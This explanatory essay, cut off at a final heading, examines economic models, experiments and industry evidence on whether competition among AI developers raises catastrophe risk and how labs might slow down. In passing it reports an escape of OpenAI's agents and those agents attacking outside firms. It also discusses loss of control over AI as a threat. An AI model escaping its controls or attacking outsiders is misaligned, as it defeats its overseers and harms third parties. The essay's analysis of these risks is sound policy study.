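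Above a certain number of firms, the race continues even though the firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. That would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. They could be sincere and well informed and still act in a way that leaves them all worse off.

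The result depends on firms dividing a fixed pool of resources. If each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, more resources can reduce the danger because the firms spend some of them on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) likewise finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given level of research effort stays the same.

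*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for every rival after the second. Polborn is an author of both papers, so the disagreement must come from the models' different assumptions.

In the 2025 model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions give it a better chance of winning, but if any developer crosses an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits them all. The risk therefore depends only on whoever has the loosest restrictions. A stricter developer loses ground without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. All developers end up at the level chosen by the most reckless one, which is the one that values winning most.

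Polborn uses the story of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, to illustrate how people value winning. When Compton first heard that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he thought accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. A person who held to that view would place no value on winning. But Compton later decided he could accept a risk of up to about three in a million, and the project went on after calculations put the risk slightly below that limit. Polborn doubts that anyone could have estimated the risk so exactly.

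Developers in this model can take large risks for a small prize. In one example, winning is worth only a tenth of what a developer would lose in a catastrophe, and a developer whose technology is 10% stronger than a single rival's beats that rival about 95% of the time. A developer with no competitors would take no risk. Polborn's formula puts the chance of catastrophe at 42% with two developers and 32% with five. The chance falls because, as the number of rivals grows, loosening safety slightly is less likely to win the contest, while a developer would still lose almost as much in a catastrophe.

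The chance of catastrophe falls by less than the formula suggests, because the formula only accounts for whether a developer would benefit from loosening its restrictions slightly. With five developers, one can gain from loosening them a lot even when it would not gain from loosening them slightly. If developers can loosen their restrictions by any amount, the chance of catastrophe with five of them is about 38%, still lower than with two. Even this figure assumes that the developers settle on the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which they all drop their restrictions completely, because none of them can reduce the risk by being careful alone.

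The models therefore differ on what a developer loses by being reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reckless team that loses the race does no damage, so each team has less to lose from recklessness when there are more teams. In Polborn's model, any developer can cause the catastrophe, so the number of developers hardly changes what each one stands to lose. Polborn also assumes that the same limit applies to everyone, so ten equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. If each developer instead had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance would be about 10% with two developers and 40% with ten.

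A shared limit is plausible if all developers use the same technique and it fails in the same way for all of them. It doesn't fit accidents that depend on one company's precautions, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, because each additional developer that runs such tests adds another chance of an accident. A fixed pool of resources is a fair assumption for the next year or two, because chips are scarce, but over a longer period new companies can attract new money. More developers probably mean more danger from accidents of this kind, but it is less clear that merging ten companies into two would make the remaining two more careful.

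Underestimating risk can affect a developer's behavior in much the same way as a stronger incentive to win. Polborn's developers differ only in how much they value winning, but when the risk is small, a developer that believes it is half its true size behaves much like one that values winning twice as much. If that developer is the most reckless and sets the pace, rivals will match it even if they estimate the risk correctly, so one company's mistake could make the whole industry less careful.

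### How much speed safety costs

All of these models assume that a developer gives up some speed or competitive strength by being careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise assumes that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. This can't be true of every safety measure, since some improve everyday reliability, which customers pay for. The assumption fits best where a safeguard protects outsiders rather than customers, or delays a launch.

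Spending computing power on safety research may slow a lab only slightly. Gan assumes that a racing lab uses 50% of its computing power for research on stronger models and 5% for safety research. By his formula, moving all of the 5% to research on stronger models would shorten an 18-month phase of development by only about two weeks. The percentages are illustrative, but the result suggests that cutting this kind of safety work would be a poor way to win a race.

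Waiting sets a developer back more in a race than employing safety researchers does. Anthropic's 14-day rule for internal use takes about as much time as the lab in Gan's example would save, and postponing its training run adds at least six weeks. A developer under pressure therefore has more reason to shorten tests and skip delays than to dismiss its safety researchers. It could keep a large safety budget and still launch before the safety team had finished its work, so detecting the effects of a race requires looking at schedules as well as spending.

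### How much the winner takes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the race ends when somebody wins. Choi and colleagues let the loser keep part of the market, and the size of that part decides whether there is a race at all. They give several reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage in AI:

- A company with more users collects more data on how people use its model, which helps it improve the next one.
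- A company with the best model can use it to write code and do research, so it may develop the next model faster than its rivals.
- Customers find it costly to leave an AI system that has learned their habits or become part of their work.

Some economists doubt that user data matters so much, because rivals may be able to get similar data and more of it may soon do little to improve a model.

A smaller prize for winning doesn't always slow a race, because companies can also be rewarded for speed along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share the income from the AI market in proportion to how fast they work. A team that ignores safety and works twice as fast as its rival gets two-thirds of the income. Neither team gets all of it, but either can increase its share by working faster.

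The small gaps between American developers suggest that early leads have not yet grown into lasting dominance. That could change if AI takes over more of AI research. A race can start before anyone knows whether leads will last, because companies act on the prize they expect. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita's model assumes firms believe that being first is enormously valuable. If that belief is wrong, firms could fully understand the danger and still take too much risk because they overestimate the reward.

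### When firms choose again and again

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once. Real companies train and launch one AI system after another, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time. Being able to respond can make restraint possible where a single choice would not.

Suppose the two firms in the first prisoner's dilemma above play repeatedly, and each takes care until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A firm that rushes now gains 2 immediately (12 instead of 10) but loses 8 in each later round (2 instead of 10). If the chance of another round is always above 20%, the expected loss is larger than the gain, so both firms have reason to stay careful.

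This kind of restraint depends on whether each firm can see what the other has done, but a company's internal use of a new model, or its decision to shorten tests, may stay hidden for months. Repeated interaction can also reduce safety. In an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

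Restraint is hardest to keep up if the firms know which round will be the last. Neither has anything to lose afterwards, so both rush in that round. Since both know this, neither can expect a reward for restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If they don't know when the race will end, they can still cooperate, but this gets harder as the end becomes more likely. When a company believes its next model could settle the race, it has little reason to worry about how its rivals will treat it afterwards.

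## Whether one firm can slow down when its rivals may not

If one firm slows down, its rival may pull ahead or slow down too, depending on how dangerous the race is and how soon each firm can see what the other is doing.

### A race against safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the fastest possible) and change speed at any moment. Safety research and public preparedness advance at a fixed speed, g, which neither firm can change. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety work can handle. Above that level, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

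A firm can either race, moving at full speed, or pace, moving only as fast as safety work does. If a firm pauses after it has already gone past the safe level, its existing system stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races. Since α is larger than β, profits still grow, at rate α − β, when both race. Firms discount future profits at rate r. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate is the same, λ, at any distance above the safe level. If the firms start level with each other and with safety work, each firm's future profits are worth the following multiples of one year's current profit:

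- Both pace forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

If the discount rate is 0.3 a year, net profit growth (α − β) is 0.2 and the safety speed is 0.5, joint pacing is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1), or 5. Joint racing is worth 1 / (0.1 + λ), where λ is the hazard rate. Racing would be worth 10 if it carried no danger. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year it is worth 5, the same as pacing, and at any higher rate both firms would do better by pacing together.

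### Three levels of danger

The firms' actual behavior also depends on how much of that net growth comes from each side. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, Fudenberg and Koh's conditions divide the possible hazard rates at (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 and (1 − g)α = 0.2.

| Hazard rate per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
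| 0.25 | 2.9 | 5 | Only pacing |

At a hazard rate of 0.05, the firms race because racing is more profitable for both, so they have no coordination problem for a voluntary agreement to solve. The public might still want them to slow down, because the firms count only their own lost profits.

At 0.15, both firms would rather pace, but both may keep racing. Suppose one firm is far enough ahead that it can slow to the speed of safety work for a year and still lead. It avoids about a 14% chance of disaster during that year, but it ends the year less capable than it would have been, which lowers its later profits by about 18%. If its rival never slows down, the lost profits outweigh the added safety. If the rival slows down too, weaker competition makes up part of the loss, and the firm's later profits are only about 10% lower. Each firm is therefore willing to slow down if it expects the other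 to do the same.

A firm that is level with its rival or behind it gains even less by slowing alone, since the rival moves ahead and exposes both to the same danger. But the loss from a failed attempt to slow down can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down, sees its rival catch up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5% less than one that never slowed.

At 0.25, the danger is high enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Racing at every stage is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

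Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. If two level firms are already past the safe level, they have to wait for safety work to catch up, losing growth while the danger continues. With the numbers above, they would wait for up to about one year at a hazard rate of 0.15 and about two years at 0.25. If safety work needed longer than that to catch up, they would race, even though they would have paced from a safe start. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. If developers are close to that limit now, putting off a slowdown could make it harder to achieve later.

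When safety research moves faster, a firm gives up less speed by pacing itself. If safety work advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would become possible at a hazard rate of 0.04, and racing would stop being an equilibrium above 0.08. At a safety speed of 0.1, these thresholds would be 0.18 and 0.36. This fits Amodei's account of why he rejected a slowdown in 2023 and wants one now. He compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that today's models are so informative that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

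The model assumes that both firms know the hazard rate and the safe level. If the true rate were 0.15 and both firms believed it was 0.08, they would think racing was better for both. A rival's promise to slow down would not change their minds, but better evidence of the danger would.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

At moderate levels of danger, two firms can both keep to a slower pace if each threatens to race from then on once the other speeds up, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The threat is weaker when a firm can speed up in secret.

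Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between a firm building a system and deploying it. The firm's rival finds out only at deployment, so the firm can race in secret during the delay. By the time the rival responds, it can no longer close the firm's lead, and the firm keeps the extra profit until a disaster happens.

With the same growth and discount rates as before, their formulas give the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

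| Hazard rate per year | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | About 6 months |
| 0.12 | About 13 months |
| 0.15 | About 3 years |
| Above 0.20 | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If profits, discounting and danger all moved four times as fast, the tolerable delays would be a quarter as long, so six months would become about six weeks. It is also an equilibrium for all the firms to race, however long or short the delay, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

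Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. This works only if the information reaches rivals. An evaluator who checks a company's safety practices but keeps its capabilities confidential may make that company safer, but rivals would still not know whether it had sped up.

### A scenario with three labs

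Fudenberg and Koh explain when firms can slow down together. For an illustrative scenario, Gan calculates how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule.

The scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs always gives 5% of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between customers and research on stronger models. One lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds. A catastrophe at any lab, meaning a loss of control over AI or a similar failure, wipes out what all three have at stake.

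When three labs race, they use 50% of their computing power on stronger models and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they use 0.06% on stronger models and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. Gan also assumes the 50% share, then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose it. The model calculates the 69 months from all of these inputs. A share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, which would be much harder to enforce than a moderate slowdown.

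### The contest and the shared hazard

In Gan's model, three racing labs go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. Each wants to win the prize, an incentive Gan calls the contest. Each also counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest, which is an externality between labs. The model does not include harm to the public, which is a further externality.

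Gan measures each force by how much a one-month delay would have to cut the hazard for a lab to accept it. With discounting alone, the required cut is 0.25 percentage points. Releasing sooner also improves the lab's odds of winning the prize, which raises the required cut by 2.5 points, to 2.75. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, the required cut then triples to 8.25 points.

| Forces at work | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on stronger models | Chance of catastrophe |
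|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 8.25 points | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest from the full race cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count the whole hazard, the chance drops to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The fewer losses a lab counts, the more it will speed up for the same prize.

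The contest explains less of the gap when the race is less dangerous. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%. The shared hazard then explains more than half. Which force matters more therefore depends on a probability that experts dispute. The calculation no longer works below about 12%, because no contest, however strong, would lead labs to choose the 50% share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

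### What would slow the three labs

Gan finds that two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on stronger models and finish in about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. A third lab raises the chance to 75%, and a fourth or fifth to 81%. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard if every lab keeps the same research share. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down in response, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

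**Open publication.** If every lab immediately published its research on stronger models, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's discoveries would also speed up all the others, so it would have to consider all the risk its research added. In practice, though, labs publish late and keep some work private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. The model covers only the danger that AI escapes human control, so it leaves out criminals who might use what the labs publish.

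If only one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from the careful lab itself. Even if its rivals did not react, the chance would fall to about 61%, because one of three sources of danger would almost disappear.

By Gan's formulas, this cuts the careful lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1%, because its rivals finish in about 20 months and it finishes about four years after them. If it slows down less, cutting its research to 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe falls only to 68%. Rivals don't always respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too. They speed up if the prize is less than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses.

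Gan's result depends on each firm adding its own share of danger. In Polborn's model, the least careful firm alone determines the risk, so one firm's restraint reduces the risk only if that firm was the least careful. A firm that slows down by itself therefore does the most good when accidents depend on each firm's own precautions.

The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but lets each developer set its own pace. To see what such measures could do, Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%. Labs respond by racing harder, putting all of their remaining computing power into stronger models. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed. If audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third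 of the benefit. Audits still reduce the risk in these examples, but they don't weaken a lab's reasons to hurry.

### The case for staying at the frontier

If one company's restraint achieves so little, a company that fears AI may do more good by staying in the race. Anthropic is the best-known proponent of this view. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it was founded in the belief that AI might have as much impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". A passage attributed to Anthropic, which the commenter kouteiheika copied into an online discussion, calls the decision to go ahead anyway "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground".

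Amodei adds two reasons. Anthropic hopes that building carefully and still succeeding commercially will "make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a "race to the top". He also argues that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he thinks building AI too fast is reckless, so he does not treat this as a reason to go as fast as possible.

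A commenter on a discussion of *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic publication, points out that a company could believe the chance of disaster was well above zero and still justify its conduct, as long as it thought it had better alignment techniques than its competitors and cared more about using them. The commenter suspects a simpler explanation, that Anthropic got closer to money and power.

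Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful lab would cause a disaster in 10% of the cases where it won the race, and each of its two rivals in 30%. If the careful lab left, the overall risk of disaster would be 30%. If it stayed and had a one-in-three chance of winning, the risk would be about 23%. But if its presence made everyone hurry and added ten points to each lab's risk, the overall risk would be about 33%. In this example, staying reduces the danger only if it adds less than about seven points to each lab's risk. In Gan's scenario, a third lab adds 22 points to the overall risk, although that lab is no more careful than the other two.

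### Whether others would build it anyway

The models partly support the claim that rivals would go ahead regardless. In Gan's scenario, when one lab nearly halts, it delays the other two by only about two months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a rival determined to race gains no safety by slowing down.

But Fudenberg and Koh also show that a rival's determination to race depends on circumstances. At moderate levels of danger, each firm may race only because it expects the other to. A company that says it won't slow down because its rivals never will could make that prediction come true, since it gives them no reason to slow down. At higher levels of danger, the leading firm gains by slowing down first.

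Several OpenAI employees say they are willing to slow down if others do. Axios quotes Leo Gao, who compares the coming acceleration of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Sam Altman, who had long favoured rapid progress, said after his company's agents attacked outside firms that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If leaders at rival companies agree, the belief that nobody else will stop is at least partly wrong, and a credible common rule would have more support than their conduct suggests.

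New York legislator Alex Bores doubts that the companies mean it. According to Axios, he complains that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If only competition keeps a company from slowing down, it should welcome a rule that binds its rivals too. Opposition to one bill is weak evidence that a company is insincere, since it may object to the bill's details or prefer a national law. But repeated opposition to every kind of binding rule would be hard to reconcile with the claim that only competition prevents restraint.

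Critics also reject the claim of inevitability on historical grounds. They argue that OpenAI, including researchers who later founded Anthropic, brought forward the huge investment in language models by showing that it worked, and that Google and Chinese companies committed fully only after ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. Even if this is right, it applies more to starting the race than to leaving it now, when many companies have the money and knowledge to continue.

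### Whether a careful leader sets the standard

Neither Gan's model nor Fudenberg and Koh's includes a firm that copies its rival's safety practices, so neither can show whether a race to the top works. Fudenberg and Koh's model does let a leader influence its rival's speed. The leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both then move at the pace of safety work. In this equilibrium the leader loses its lead, so a company can't set the pace this way and also stay ahead.

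A race to the top is most plausible for failures that hurt customers, because customers pay for reliability. Anthropic also cites safety frameworks as evidence that developers copy good practice. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. In Gan's scenario, the race takes 18 months, so a safeguard that spread this slowly would arrive almost at the end. The post accepts that a leader can do some good but argues that government must also hold everyone to a minimum standard. It notes that Anthropic doesn't appear to have claimed that competition over safety would be enough.

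When another developer publishes a similar framework, it is hard to tell why. It may have copied Anthropic, but it may also have expected regulation or wanted to reassure business customers. Companies with similar frameworks can also differ greatly in how much care they take.

Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes a tension built into the strategy. To influence its rivals, Anthropic must remain competitive at the frontier of a technology it calls dangerous. The faster it advances, the more its case for safety depends on rivals copying its precautions as well as its products. If they copy only the products, Anthropic will have sped up the race without making it safer.

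The case also requires the leader to be careful enough. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon. According to Axios, Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. A company can try its best, and do more than its rivals, and still act irresponsibly if its precautions are inadequate. A lab that is slightly safer than its rivals may still improve the odds by staying in the race, but only if its presence speeds up the race very little.

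### Competition with China

Many people who would accept a common rule for American companies object that it would not bind China. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making this argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead, he said, "then nothing else matters".

His premise doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a country with a lead could use part of it to slow down even if China never did. Amodei estimates that American developers are at most six to twelve months ahead in most cases, but SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips. He therefore opposes helping China's AI industry during those years. If the chip gap limits how fast Chinese companies can catch up, restricting their access to chips could give American developers more time for safety work.

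Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan therefore treats a year as the longest delay a regulator could accept.

How much a year's delay reduces the risk depends on how labs use it. In the three-lab scenario, a common rule that delays the finish by no more than 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, while a rule with no limit on the delay cuts it to 6%. But that calculation assumes that the computing power saved goes to customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also considers a lab that first puts all of its computing power into safety research, then develops at the normal pace while its spare power still goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe could then fall to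 8%, if safety research is productive enough, but customers would lose all the value of the lab's services over the first two years. Both results assume a level of danger and a rate of learning that nobody has measured, but they suggest that a country could use a limited lead to reduce the risk a good deal.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing China to build superintelligence is not the safe choice, for three reasons. First, the United States could lose the race, or win and then lose its advantage to spies. Second, a race could lead to war. If either side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might automate military decisions to keep up, or strike while it still could. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict. Third, whoever built superintelligence first might fail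 to control it, in which case neither country would win.

The paper also argues that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies release models at least as often as American ones, but that shows they are competing for customers and is little evidence of a national plan to build superintelligence. Beijing's intentions are hard to observe and could change quickly, especially if American leaders keep describing AI as a contest that one country must win. The warnings about war and loss of control do not depend on what China intends.

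Fudenberg and Koh think that their results may also apply to competition between the two countries. If both governments believed the danger was very high, each would have its own reason to slow down. If they believed it was moderate, each would need to expect the other to slow down too, and Bessent's statement gives China a reason not to expect that. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about an earlier essay by Amodei, sees only two outcomes, a treaty or a race, and wonders what evidence could persuade China to stop. Each government would also have to see the other's progress early enough to respond, but a state can hide a research programme for longer than a company can delay a product it needs to sell.

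## Experiments and other industries on competition and risk

The race models predict what well-informed competitors will do. Researchers have checked parts of that prediction in games played for money and in industries that keep records of their failures.

Economists call a contest a tournament when rank decides the reward, and someone who is losing a tournament can gain by gambling. For example, a player who trails by 10 points with one move left will lose by taking a safe 5 points, but could win by taking a 20% chance at 15. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reviews earlier tournament experiments, in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. The effect also depended on the rules, the players' gender and whether they had won or lost before.

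### A race with a known risk

Those experiments rarely let players repeatedly take a risk that both speeds them up and grows over time. Domingos and Han designed a game that does. They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half. An unsafe move also earned more points in that round, 2 or 2.4 compared with 0.6 or 1 for a safe move. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

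The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. For example, a player who won the 60% version after making unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who lost the race kept their points from the rounds.

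The table shows what each of two players could expect to earn if both did the same thing throughout, and how people played from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe moves people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, two players lose nothing by rushing. At 60% or 90%, they would do far better if both played safe, yet more than half of their moves were unsafe. The rules help explain this, because a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who makes none. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, that move carries a 10% chance of a setback but raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

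Players had to pass a comprehension test, and the screen showed them their current risk in every round. Some may still have reasoned badly about the danger, but they knew about it, so the experiment gives some support to the incentive explanation.

### How players responded to their rivals

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data: that people would play more safely at a 90% maximum than at 60%, and that people more willing to take risks, as measured by a choice among six gambles, would make more unsafe moves. The results from 338 participants supported neither prediction.

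Domingos and Han added the 10% version after people had behaved differently from what their theory predicted. Unsafe play was 8 percentage points more common in that version, a barely statistically significant difference. However, about 69% of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in unsafe play is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

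The data did not support their predictions, so they searched it for other patterns. Such findings are weaker evidence, because a wide enough search will turn up some patterns by chance. In the clearest pattern, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival's last move was unsafe, depending on the statistical model. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then do so 64% to 71% of the time. In the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

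Both players knew the exact risk, so neither could learn anything about the danger from what the other did, which rules out an information cascade. Players may have been retaliating or trying to keep up, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one model, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played safe. In a slightly different version of that model, the effect is smaller and not statistically significant. In a simpler model, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe. The effect of being ahead or behind is hard to study in this game because unsafe moves put players ahead, so habitually reckless players are often in the lead.

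Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more carefully people would have played alone. Setbacks also hurt only the person who took the risk. People might be more careful if a setback could also harm strangers, or less careful if it harmed only strangers.

### Language models in the same game

Researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven models into the same two-player race and compared them with 340 of the human players. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Its prompt gave the maximum risk, the state of the race and the previous moves, and the two copies chose without seeing each other's decision.

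Over the first five rounds, 56% of people's moves were unsafe. The figure was 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

People also differed from one another far more than most of the models differed between races. Pham and colleagues found 11 common patterns in the opening rounds. The human players showed all 11, while every run of Claude Opus 5 followed one of two. Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at the higher levels, which is the more profitable choice at each level when both players act alike. People hardly adjusted to the level of risk.

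Pham and colleagues then measured which facts about the race best predicted an unsafe move. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind. The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of these facts. Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as cautious raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models that received both descriptions.

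Two of the models also played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results do little to settle the theoretical dispute over whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. For all these reasons, the models' play is a poor guide to what executives would do.

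### Garages that let polluting cars pass

Real firms have more at stake than £2. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the private garages that test vehicle emissions in New York State. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year, and losing a customer can also mean losing repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. Because the state fixes the price of a test, garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can do so by cheating, for example by clearing a car's stored fault codes just before the test.

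Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after they adjusted for the area and the car's model, age and mileage. The average pass rate was 93%, so an increase of 0.09 points means that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

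Garages don't choose their locations at random, and those in busy areas might simply test cleaner cars or learn tricks from their neighbours. Three comparisons make these explanations less likely:

- Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Rivals had a larger effect on the tests that are easiest to manipulate.
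- Rivals had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

The first few rivals had the largest effect, but it continued to grow until the sixth. That growth fits the models in which extra competitors add danger, probably because each garage causes damage separately. Garages in their first year of testing were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency.

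Nearby competition probably accounts for only part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older, more easily manipulated test estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Counting only rivals within two blocks also understates competition, since drivers can go farther. The effect appeared even though the state was monitoring garages. In 2010 inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 audits and revoked 66 licences.

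Researchers have found similar conduct in other industries. Bennett and colleagues cite one study in which competing liver-transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list, and another in which credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. These cases also point to incentives more than to mistaken beliefs, since a mechanic who clears fault codes to get a car through an emissions test knows what he is doing. Garages and rating agencies please paying customers in ways that harm others, so competition for customers works against the public.

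### Airlines before and after deregulation

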